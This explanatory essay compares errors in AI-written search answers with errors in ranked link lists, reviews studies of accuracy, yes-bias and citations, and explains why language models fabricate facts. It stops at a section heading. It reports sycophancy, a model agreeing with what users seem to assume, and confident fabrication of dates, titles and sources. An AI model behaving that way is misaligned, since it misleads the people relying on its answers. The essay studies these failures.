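# Errors in AI-generated answers compared with search results

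## What changes when a search engine writes the answer

A search engine finds web pages relevant to a user's query. For most of the web's history, it returned a link list, a ranked page of search results from which the user picks, reads and judges sources. Search engines and AI assistants now also return direct answers, which a language model writes in reply to the query, with or without citations. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. The best-known direct answer is the AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its link list for some queries.

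Lists of links and direct answers go wrong in different ways. A list may rank a bad page first. A direct answer may misreport a good page, or report it correctly to someone whose situation it does not fit. The two formats therefore differ in their error profiles, meaning the kind, frequency, severity and ease of detection of their errors. A single accuracy figure cannot capture these differences, because two systems that are each right 90% of the time may differ greatly in how easily users can spot the errors.

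### One query in four formats

"How did the Romans tell time at night?" is a query with a documented history at Google, and it shows the differences well.

To produce a list of links, a search engine first builds an index, a record of which words occur on which pages. When a user enters a query, the engine retrieves candidate pages from the index, scores each for relevance and sorts them. The user sees titles, addresses and short extracts, then opens and reads a page or two. A user who wants to know about timekeeping at night but opens a page about sundials can see that it concerns the daytime and go back for another.

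In January 2014 Google added the featured snippet, a passage that it copies from one page and displays above the other results. Google wrote in a 2018 post that the snippet for a query about how Romans told time at night used to name sundials, which are useless in the dark. Many pages connected Romans with sundials and few discussed the night, so the system's confidence was too low to answer the exact question, and it showed the answer to "How did Romans tell time" instead. The page behind the snippet also explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, so anyone who clicked through could have found the right answer. Google later changed the snippet to water clocks.

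An AI Overview is a newly written summary rather than an extract from one page. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised version of Gemini, the company's language model, writes it by working with the systems that rank ordinary results. The top results should support the summary, which includes links to supporting pages. For the Roman query, it could take sundials from one page and water clocks from another and explain the role of each. That would correct the fault in the old snippet, but it would also give the user a sentence that appears on none of the pages and that no publisher has checked for accuracy.

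Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, run searches in the background and answer the user in conversation, with the reply filling the screen. Google's version is AI Mode. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a separate tab inside Google Search that replies in generated prose instead of ranked results and accepts follow-up questions. Users can scroll past an AI Overview to the usual list of results, but in a conversation they have to go and look for it.

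### How a system writes an answer from web pages

Most of these products use retrieval-augmented generation. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method: the system retrieves web documents that match the query, appends them to the prompt (the text that the model receives as input) and asks the model to answer from them. In practice the process has five steps, and each can fail on its own.

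The system begins by rewriting the query. Google's AI Mode issues many related searches at once, across subtopics and data sources, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". It also uses context from earlier in the conversation. If someone asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then asks which one lives longer, the second search has to include both animals. The system can misinterpret the question, lose the context after several turns, or apply old context to an unrelated question. The user's wording can also bias the search results and the answer. In 2018 Google admitted that people who asked whether reptiles were good pets and people who asked whether they were bad pets got contradictory snippets, because the system favoured pages that agreed with the question. In 2025 it gave nearly the same warning about AI Mode, using iguanas as the example.

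The system then fetches pages, matching them to the query partly by words and partly by numerical representations of meaning. Matching by meaning can find a relevant page that uses none of the user's terms, but it can also let in pages that are similar without being relevant. The best page may be missing from the index or out of date. For odd or rare queries, there may be hardly any good pages, which Google calls a "data void", and the search can then return satire or spam instead.

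Web pages are long, so the system then selects passages and discards the rest. It can keep a rule and drop the exception two paragraphs later. The sundial snippet was this kind of error, because it was the wrong passage from the right page.

Once the search has retrieved passages, the model writes an answer. It can draw on the query, the passages and what it learned in training, and nothing in the method restricts it to the passages. It can misread a passage, treat two people with the same name as one, drop a qualifier such as "sometimes", or fill a gap with something plausible. It can also combine two pages that disagree into a single statement that doesn't mention the disagreement.

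Last, the system attaches citations. The model may produce them as it writes, or another component may match finished sentences to pages. Either way, a link can lead to a page that covers the topic without stating the claim, and if the model writes the link itself, the page may not exist.

Small failure rates add up along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each step independently succeeds 98 percent of the time and that no later step corrects an earlier error. All five steps then succeed about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). Real steps are not independent, and a good model may ignore a bad passage, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But a test of the writing step alone, with perfect passages supplied, will tend to overstate the whole system's accuracy.

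### Hallucination, fabrication and supported claims

People tend to call all of these failures hallucinations, which hides where they came from. The term commonly covers model output stated as fact that is false or has no basis in the sources. Google uses it more narrowly, for cases in which a model confidently presents inaccurate information, so an unsourced true statement would not count.

A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents a specific item, such as a date, quotation or link. A chatbot would be fabricating if it attributed a remark about water clocks to a Roman author who never made it. Sadeddine and colleagues note that systems with web search can make up sources and can also attribute made-up statements to real ones.

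A claim is supported if the pages cited for it state or imply it, whether or not it is true. An answer may faithfully repeat a page that is wrong, or it may be right but link to a page on something else. The sundial snippet was both true and supported, since the Romans did use sundials and the page supported the statement. A check for hallucinations would therefore have found none, even though the passage did not answer the question.

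### The work that passes from user to system

When a search engine returns a list of links, it ranks the pages, but the user still chooses among them, mostly without noticing, using cues such as the publisher's name and whether the page is selling something. When the engine writes a direct answer, it chooses the sources before the user sees anything. Users who check the answer's links can see part of that choice.

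The search engine also summarizes the pages, so the user no longer reads them. Someone who opens a page sees the heading, the date and the paragraph after the relevant one, and can notice, for example, that an article on Roman clocks is about daylight.

When pages disagree, someone reading a list of links has to reconcile them, or at least learns that they conflict. This is tiring, and people do it badly if they stop at the first page. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield counts it as a large gain that the first link a person happens to click no longer frames everything they read afterward, but he adds that the problem of sourcing remains. A summary can give a fairer first view than one randomly chosen page, but this depends on how the model handled the conflict, which the user cannot see.

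Readers of search results also have to work out which information applies to them. For example, the steps for setting up call forwarding depend on the phone company. In 2018, Google dealt with this by letting users, who knew their own carrier, choose the matching snippet. A system that writes a single paragraph must ask which carrier the user has, cover every carrier, or guess.

The last job is deciding that nothing reliable turned up. People can see when a page of results is poor, and they give up or rephrase the query. A language model can write as fluently from bad pages as from good ones, so readers lose that warning unless the developer builds in a replacement. Google's replacement is triggering, in which the search engine decides whether to show a direct answer for a query. As a result, AI Overviews appear far more often for some kinds of query than for others.

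### The dispute over *Rethinking Search*

Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google Research made the case for handing over these jobs in *Rethinking Search* (2021), three years before Google launched AI Overviews. They stressed that it was a research proposal, not a product plan. They argued that people with a question want to consult an expert, but a search engine gives them references instead. They saw the ranked list as a symptom of this problem, since it offers possible answers and leaves the user with the mental work of sorting them. Earlier attempts at direct answers had not solved this. Answers written by people covered few questions and varied in quality, and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database, could supply only short facts.

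"Rethinking Search: Making Domain Experts out of Dilettantes" proposed a more radical change than retrieval-augmented generation, which was to eliminate the index. A single model would learn which words go together and which documents contain them. Each document would have an identifier that the model could read or produce much as it does a word. Training would replace indexing, and running the model would replace retrieval and ranking. The identifiers mattered because an ordinary language model learns that the sky is blue without learning which document said so, and therefore cannot justify what it writes. The subtitle calls such models "dilettantes" for this reason.

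Metzler and colleagues gave the example of a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant documents with extracts, while a plain language model writes a coherent paragraph with no sign of how authoritative or complete it is. The system they had in mind would lay out the evidence for both benefits and risks and cite its sources, like a well-made Wikipedia article. They listed hallucination among the unsolved problems and warned that a separate component for adding citations to finished text could produce citations that do not match it. They also had no settled method for teaching the model new pages or making it forget deleted ones.

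Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, rejected the proposal on two grounds. Their technical objection was that a language model learns the form of language without access to its meaning, so its text does not express a body of information, and nothing in the design would tie that text to the source it cites. They also held that it was a category error to expect arithmetic or reasoning from such models, but models now do both well. Retrieval partly answers the complaint about citations by giving the model real passages to use as it writes, though the model can still depart from them.

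Shah and Bender's other argument does not depend on how good the models are. People search to learn what exists and to work out what they want, as well as to look things up, and for those first two purposes the range of results is itself informative. Someone who asks who can help them avoid eviction will match pages from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list lets the person see this range, which a single synthesised answer hides. Similarly, an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A list of links shows the organisations' names, so the person might realise that the name matters. Shah and Bender expected a language model to return a plausible string of digits without that context. They also thought that an answer seems more final than a pointer to a source. Their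 example was a 2021 featured snippet in which Google answered "Kannada" to a question about India's ugliest language, when it should have challenged the question.

The snippet in that illustration went wrong without a language model, so the example also shows a weakness of conventional search. They granted that, in a list of links, misinformation can rise in the rankings and appear beside credible pages, and that users may take a page of biased results for a picture of the world. They accepted direct answers for simple lookups and for finding an item the user already knows, except on sensitive matters, such as how much alcohol one may drink while taking an opioid painkiller. Two years later, in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they again objected that the field was rushing ahead without enough study of how people would use such systems.

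The two papers disagree more about which searches are typical than about facts. Sorting through ten links wastes people's time if most of them want one fact, but the links are part of the help if many people don't yet know what to ask. Later products adopted the aim of *Rethinking Search* but not its architecture, since they kept the index and put the model after it. An AI Overview with links beneath it is a compromise between the two positions, though it helps the eviction searcher only if that person scrolls down.

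### How far direct answers have spread

Shah and Bender also complained that nobody had shown any public demand for such a system. In March 2025 Google said AI Overviews had more than a billion users. In June 2026 the company's figure passed 2.5 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. These figures are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests, because Google shows the summaries without users asking for them. They count the people who were shown a summary, not how many read it, relied on it or clicked a link afterwards.

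AI Mode is a better guide to preference, because people have to enter it. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers who opted in, and had 75 million daily users by the third quarter of that year (Search Engine Journal, *Google Q3 Report*). Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that it accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in October 2026, according to data from the web traffic company Similarweb, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Longer queries give the system more information about the user's circumstances, but also more details it could get wrong.

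Users' choice to use AI Mode is hard to separate from Google's design. According to Goodwin's headline, AI Overviews drove the growth of AI Mode, and Chow (2026), in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, described Google as making it easier to move from results to conversation. In July 2026 Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across the two features. By November Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concluded that AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search were becoming a single product.

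Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave also offer AI-assisted answers, and several chatbots can search the web. The chatbots' share of searches is harder to measure. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported a billion users for the Gemini app in October 2026, but that total includes people who use it to write letters or code as well as those who use it in place of a search engine.

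## Comparing the errors of link lists and written answers

As direct answers spread, people may become better or worse informed, depending on how the errors in those answers compare with the errors people pick up from lists of links. Comparing them requires combining the parts of each format's error profile.

The expected harm per question from one kind of error is the share of answers that contain it, times the probability that it goes unnoticed, times the harm it does when a person acts on it. The total is the sum over all kinds of error. Suppose two systems are both right 90 percent of the time. The first fails by returning pages on the wrong topic, which users notice nine times in ten, so it misleads 1 person in 100. The second fails by stating wrong numbers in fluent prose, which users notice only twice in ten, so it misleads 8 in 100. If acting on a wrong number also does five times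 as much damage, the second system is forty times as harmful at the same accuracy. Studies of search mostly measure frequency, which itself takes more than one number to describe.

### Right, wrong and undecided

A system can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures with three ratios. The ratios use Q, the number of questions for which a system returned something usable; D, the number that got a definite answer; and C, the number that got a correct one.

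- Conditional accuracy = C ÷ D
- End-to-end accuracy = C ÷ Q
- Uncertainty rate = (Q − D) ÷ Q

End-to-end accuracy is therefore conditional accuracy multiplied by the share of questions that received a definite answer. The share answered wrongly is (D − C) ÷ Q, or 1 minus the correct and undecided shares.

Liu and colleagues started with a public collection of 307,706 Chinese search queries, with passages that people had graded for relevance. They kept the 135,860 queries that had at least one passage containing the answer. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to select yes-or-no questions (one example in its instructions was whether 39.5 degrees is a fever). The model also removed questions that depended on opinion or personal circumstances, and extracted the correct answer from the passage. This left 12,165 questions, 8,385 with the answer yes and 3,780 with the answer no. More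 than half are about health.

Between January and March 2026 the researchers put these questions to nine systems. Three were the search engines Baidu, Bing China and Sogou, and three were the summaries those engines generate, which Liu and colleagues call AI Overviews after Google's product. The other three were language models without web search: Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 itself.

A list of links doesn't answer yes or no, so the researchers simulated someone reading it. Three language models classified the text of each of the top ten results as yes, no or uncertain, and each result received the majority label. A "lazy" reader accepts the first result labelled yes or no. A "diligent" reader takes the first three such results and follows the majority. Readers who run out of results reach no decision. The same classifiers labelled the generated summaries, while the models without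 search had to choose among yes, no and uncertain themselves.

The results below use the lazy reader for the link lists. The last column follows from the others by subtraction.

| System | Conditional accuracy | End-to-end accuracy | Uncertainty rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, links | 75.2% | 71.8% | 4.5% | 23.7% |
| Bing China, links | 74.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% | 23.5% |
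| Sogou, links | 74.1% | 61.6% | 16.8% | 21.6% |
| Baidu, summary | 73.8% | 58.4% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Bing, summary | 74.3% | 61.3% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| Sogou, summary | 74.2% | 56.3% | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 78.9% | 33.7% | 57.3% | 9.0% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 73.6% | 47.9% | 34.9% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 55.3% | 24.4% | 20.3% |

Conditional accuracy varies little across the nine systems, from 73.2 to 78.9 percent. End-to-end accuracy ranges from 61.6 to 71.8 percent for link lists, from 56.3 to 61.3 percent for summaries and from 33.7 to 55.3 percent for models without search. Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems differ mainly in whether they answer at all. Link lists gave their simulated readers the most right answers and also the most wrong ones (last column).

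Someone who answered yes to every question would be right 68.9 percent of the time, which is higher than the end-to-end accuracy of every system except Baidu's link list.

### When no answer is better than a wrong one

Qwen-Max has the highest conditional accuracy of the nine and the lowest end-to-end accuracy. It gave a definite answer to 42.7 percent of questions and was right on 78.9 percent of those. Per 100 questions, that is 33.7 right answers, about 9 wrong ones and 57.3 questions without a definite answer. Switching from Qwen-Max to Baidu's links adds 38 right answers and about 15 wrong ones per 100 questions.

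Baidu's links give more right answers than Qwen-Max but also more wrong ones, so which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, an unanswered question 0 and a wrong answer −c, then per hundred questions Baidu's links score 71.8 − 23.7c and Qwen-Max scores 33.7 − 9.0c. The two are equal when c is about 2.6. The links are the better tool for settling a bet over an actor's age, because c is well below that. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, c is far above 2.6 and Qwen-Max scores higher.

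But Qwen-Max's score falls to zero when c reaches about 3.7, and above that a person would do better to ignore its answers too. This threshold is the ratio of right to wrong among its definite answers (78.9 ÷ 21.1), so a system can raise it only by declining questions it would have got wrong. On this scoring, Qwen-Max is the best of the nine in a fairly narrow range, where a mistake is 2.6 to 3.7 times as bad as a right answer is good, and above that range none of the nine is good enough to act on alone.

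Scoring an open question as zero is also a simplification, because people can look elsewhere. If a Qwen-Max user looked up every open question through Baidu's links, and the links did as well on those questions as on the rest, the user would get about 75 right answers and 23 wrong ones per hundred, slightly better than with Baidu alone. The open questions are probably harder than average, so the real gain would be smaller and might disappear.

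### Questions whose answer is no

All nine systems did better when the correct answer was yes, and the gap was by far the largest for the link lists. Among definite decisions, the lazy reader was right on more than 88 percent of the yes questions but only 32 to 45 percent of the no questions, a gap of at least 43 points. Random guessing would have done better on the no questions. The generated summaries were right on more than 82 percent of the yes questions and less than 60 percent of the no questions, a gap of at least 22 points. The models without search were right on more than 77 percent and less than 65 percent, a gap of at least 12 points.

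Reading more pages helped only on the yes questions, where the diligent reader's accuracy rose above 91 percent. Accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same. A majority vote corrects mistakes that are independent of one another, but web pages that repeat the same popular belief contain the same mistakes.

For search engines, Liu and colleagues suggest that direct support for a claim is easier to find on the web than explicit contradiction. For example, few people write pages saying that an herb does nothing for the liver, but its sellers write many pages that match a search for the herb and the liver. For language models, the researchers point to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to assume. Both could affect a generated summary, because a model writes it from retrieved pages. But the summaries have a smaller gap than the link lists, so the model may be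 correcting some of the pages' bias toward supporting claims.

Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations, which would require asking the same question in opposite wordings. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this for Google in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, using questions about pregnancy and baby care. For example, they asked whether juice is safe for infants and whether it is unsafe. In the 118 cases where every wording produced an AI Overview, they found no evidence that the tone of the answer followed the tone of the question. That counts against the explanation that the AI simply agrees with the user, at least at Google and on that subject, but the pages themselves may still lean towards yes.

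In practice, a bias towards yes harms people who search to check a rumour, because the correct answer to many of their questions is no. The benchmark contains more than twice as many yes questions as no questions, which raises the score of any system with this bias. With equal numbers of each, the conditional accuracy of the link lists would drop from about 75 percent to somewhere in the 60s.

### Limits of the Chinese test

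DeepSeek-R1 produced the answer key, was one of the models tested, and was one of the three classifiers that graded the links and summaries. Qwen-Max was also both tested and used as a grader. To check the answer key, three people reviewed a sample of 100 labelled passages, and a majority agreed on 97. This shows that people could agree with each other about the passages, but it doesn't measure how often they agreed with DeepSeek-R1.

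Mistakes in the key would also exaggerate the gap between yes and no questions. If the model wrongly marked 5 percent of the yes questions as no, about 420 of them would make up roughly 11 percent of the smaller no group, and a system that answered them correctly would lose points. An error of that size could explain a good part of the models' gap, but not the 43-point gap of the link lists.

The marking was better checked. People labeled 600 outputs themselves and agreed with the classifiers on 86 percent of the summaries and 80 percent of the search results. Disagreement on that scale could easily shift a score by several points, so the ranking of the systems by conditional accuracy, where less than six points separate first from last, deserves little weight. The differences in end-to-end accuracy are larger and harder to attribute to marking errors.

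Unlike people, the simulated readers read the full text of every page, but they also ignore who publishes a page and what it is selling. Real searchers also have knowledge of their own. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, for instance, students diagnosed correctly 63.6 percent of the time unaided and 76.2 percent with Google search.

The label "uncertain" also means different things for the models without search and for the summaries. The researchers told the models without search to rely on internal knowledge and reply with one word, without explanation, and offered "uncertain" for cases of "insufficient confidence, ambiguity, or lack of reliable information". People rarely give a chatbot that option, so Qwen-Max could decline far less often in everyday use than the 57.3 percent recorded here. For summaries, classifiers applied "uncertain"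 to the finished text, which may have sensibly explained that the answer depends on the case. Sogou's scores also leave out 3,711 questions for which it produced no usable summary.

### The missing-baseline objection

Despite its faults, the Chinese test compared links and written answers on the same questions. Most published error rates for direct answers lack that comparison. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported an error rate of about 10 percent. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), Google objected that the test did not reflect what people search for. A more serious objection is that the rate has no baseline. The summaries doubled the number of errors if people using the links would have got 5 percent of the same questions wrong, but more than halved it if they would have got 25 percent wrong.

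The objection is valid, but it does not excuse every error. Some errors, such as invented quotations, hardly ever occur in a list of links, so their rate in written answers is informative without a comparison. Link lists and written answers can also contain the same number of errors but cause different amounts of harm, because harm depends on how severe the errors are and how easily they are detected, as well as how often they occur. A company that could cheaply prevent a dangerous error also cannot defend it by pointing to the same error on the second page of search results.

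Google said in its May 2024 post *AI Overviews* that the accuracy of the summaries was "on par" with that of featured snippets, but 9to5Google pointed out that the company published no data to support this. Hu and colleagues later compared the two features on 322 results pages that displayed both and found them inconsistent in 32.3 percent of cases. The two answers directly contradicted each other in only 1.8 percent of all pairs, but in 11.1 percent when the question called for a yes or no. The numbers differed in 18.7 percent of pairs, and another 11.8 percent differed in matters such as the seriousness of a risk or the age at which advice applies.

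When two answers flatly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The researchers did not determine which, so their figures neither confirm nor refute Google's claim. Even if AI-generated answers were as accurate as snippets, that would be weak assurance, because the accuracy of a single extract does not show how well someone would do by reading several results.

The gap in the evidence persists even in careful recent work. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected both the AI Overview and the top five links. The overviews cited only 44.4 percent of those links, and the pages they did cite scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. The researchers also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2 percent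 of the points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of the overviews contained one.

Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the links, which matters most for judging completeness. Omissions accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, but a general web page about head injuries would also omit much of what a physician would tell one particular parent. An overview could therefore score low against an ideal consultation and still be better than the links. The harmful claims are more worrying because they were in the overviews' text rather than missing from it, but their rate in the top five links is also unknown.

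### Head-to-head tests

The idea of lazy and diligent readers comes from an earlier study that graded both search results and language models' answers. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and seven language models on 150 yes/no health questions. Between 50 and 70 percent of the search results gave the correct answer, compared with about 80 percent of the models' replies.

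Much of that difference comes from pages that did not answer the question. Without those pages, the search results were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, much like the models. A reader has to skip the useless pages, but this takes little extra reading. The lazy reader needed two results or fewer on average, and the diligent one, who needed four to six, made no better decisions. Even with skipping allowed, the models were more accurate overall. But they were less dependable than their average accuracy suggests, because rewording the prompt could lower a model's accuracy from 90 percent to 75 percent or less, and GPT-4 reached only 68 percent on one of the three question sets even with the most reliable wording.

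Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also found that search engines failed on the few questions that every model got wrong. In the 2022 set, 60 percent of the top ten results were correct across all questions, compared with 4 percent for these hard ones. A person who distrusts a chatbot's answer to such a question and turns to the links will probably find the same mistake there. When the models were given three retrieved passages, they hardly ever failed if all three were correct, but their accuracy fell sharply if all three were wrong.

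The models outperformed the links in this study but had lower end-to-end accuracy than the links in the Chinese study by Liu and colleagues. The studies used different questions, languages and models, but the option to answer "uncertain" probably explains much of the reversal, since the models in the Chinese study chose it on 24 to 57 percent of questions. Both studies found links and models about equally accurate when cases without a definite answer were excluded.

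In a newer study, *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026), four specialist physicians rated GPT-4's replies and Google's top-ranked pages for 21 questions that a patient newly diagnosed with gynaecological cancer might ask. GPT-4 received one of the two highest marks for accuracy in 87 percent of ratings, compared with 67 percent for the web pages. The difference in completeness was wider. The specialists judged the web pages incomplete in 37 percent of ratings and GPT-4's replies incomplete in 1 percent. One specialist remarked that a page was technically correct throughout but did not answer the specific question. The web pages' failures were thus largely ones that a patient would notice.

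That result deserves less weight because the specialists barely agreed with one another on accuracy, their comments show that they knew which text came from ChatGPT, and a single page is a poor substitute for a search. GPT-4 was also several generations old by the time the study appeared, so the result would tend to understate what current models can do.

Some studies that compare chatbots with a search engine use the search engine's AI-generated answers as the baseline, not its list of links. *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots with "Google Search" on 80 questions from patients' organisations, but the Google text that physicians rated was its AI Overview. The physicians ranked Google last in 57 percent of cases. Google returned no overview for eight of the questions,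 and the scoring rules automatically ranked it last on those. The physicians rated the medical correctness of all four systems favourably.

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose excerpts from 200 news articles. As a baseline, they used only excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within the first three results. In February 2025 they asked eight chatbots with web search to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok tended to give a definite answer instead of declining, so they got more answers right than the free versions but also more wrong. Counting only the right answers would have missed the additional errors.

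The researchers kept only excerpts that Google could find, which fixed the link list's score at 100 percent. Their test shows that chatbots of early 2025 failed at a task that ordinary search did easily, but it could not have shown chatbots succeeding where search failed. Also, few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation they already have.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much results vary from one source or search to the next. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries and found that generated answers were less varied than traditional results and relied on more low-credibility sources. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google's link list, AI Overviews and Gemini model. On average, only 18 percent of the sources returned by either the link list or the overview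 appeared in both.

When Grossman and colleagues repeated a query or slightly reworded it, the sources behind the overview changed more than the ranked links did. Two people with the same question may therefore get answers based on different pages, and if someone reports a bad answer, others may not be able to reproduce it. The Tow Center ran each excerpt through each chatbot only once, as Kremer and colleagues did with their questions, so neither test can distinguish a system's consistent mistakes from its occasional ones.

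## Confident fabrication and why models guess

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can also show whether it had an answer. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. A model that had learned a wrong date from a web page would probably have repeated it, so the different answers suggest that the model had no date and made one up each time.

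### What counts as a fabrication

Each of those dates is a fabrication, a specific detail that the model invented and stated as fact. The researchers got similar results when they asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama (Meta's model) gave three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007. Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001 at Carnegie Mellon University. ChatGPT named the right university, so one sentence can contain both correct and invented details.

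Other false statements look like fabrications but have different causes. If a model names a prime minister who left office last year, it is repeating outdated information that a newer page would correct. If it repeats a popular misconception, it is copying an error from its training text. A model can also start with correct information and reason incorrectly. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten attempts, although the question contained everything it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spells out the word and correctly counts one.

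Kalai and colleagues also call the miscounted letters hallucinations, so their term covers more than fabrication. It is useful to separate fabrication from miscounting because the two errors need different remedies. A model can fix a miscount by working more carefully, but if it never learned a birthday, it has to look the date up or answer "I don't know."

The origin of an error is often hard to establish from outside. Researchers have detected hallucinations by comparing repeated answers for inconsistencies, which works well on cases like the three birthdays. This method misses copied errors, which come out the same every time, and would also miss an invention that the model happened to repeat.

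Lucky guesses are hard for any definition of hallucination to handle. A blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so if DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right date, its answer would have counted as valid output. An earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, leads to the opposite conclusion. According to *Innovation* (2026), that framework does not define truth apart from the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. A correct birthday would therefore count as a hallucination if it were missing from Wikipedia, while a wrong one printed there would not.

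It seems best to call a correctly guessed birthday a fabrication, since the model invented the date and it is true only by chance. The guess does no harm to the person who asked, but it gives them no reason to trust the model's next date. It can't be included in a count of false statements, however. This hardly affects the totals for birthdays, because correct guesses are rare. On yes-or-no questions, like those in the Chinese test by Liu and colleagues, about half of all blind guesses are correct, and a test that counts right answers will count those correct guesses as knowledge.

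Most guesses have some basis, however. A model may infer from a person's name and career that they were probably born in the 1970s, which is reasonable if the answer presents it as an estimate. It becomes a fabrication when the answer gives the year as 1974, as though that date came from a source.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of language from a very large collection of text. They show that errors would occur even if every statement in that text were true.

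This takes some proving, because a model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", or by reciting its training text word for word. Neither would match the distribution of language, which is what pretraining aims at. The researchers therefore compared writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. In their imaginary test, half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The result is

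error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of plausible true statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's own output that clears the cut-off with the share of real text that does. It is small after ordinary pretraining. If the model put too much or too little probability on the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities up or down would make it a better predictor of text, and training tends to find such improvements.

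The proof bounds the sorter's two kinds of mistake, accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so the share of false statements it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model writes one of those accepted statements. The share of real text it rejects is within δ of the share of the model's output that falls below the cut-off. That output consists of other false statements and true statements whose total probability is at most |V|/|E|. True and false statements each carry half the weight in the test, so the two shares add up to twice the sorting error. Twice the sorting error is therefore at most the probability that the model writes a false statement, plus |V|/|E|, plus δ.

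Sorting is easy where there is a pattern. A model that has seen enough text can recognise a misspelling, so it rarely writes one. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that never read the date can only guess at random when it sorts. Its sorting error is then near one half, and by the formula nearly all the birthdays it writes are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the paper, illustrates this with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled pictures, but it cannot learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

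To estimate how often such errors occur, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see more new ones tomorrow. The singletons stand in for facts missing from the training text, so the theorem does not mean that a model forgets whatever it has read once.

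The exact bound is lower than 20 percent because it subtracts δ, which is 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the second term is nearly 12 percentage points, which removes more than half of the 20. With a hundred million, it is 1.5 points, and about 18 remain. The theorem also assumes that facts are independent of one another and that each has only one wording. It has little bearing on famous people's birthdays, which appear many times in the training data; large models rarely get Einstein's wrong, for example.

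Calibration is part of the cause of confident fabrication in base models, although it sounds like a protection. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. A base model that is well calibrated about an unknown birthday spreads its probability over the whole year. When it generates an answer, it draws one date, and the reader can't see from the sentence that the model also gave probability to the other 364.

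### Why further training does not cure guessing

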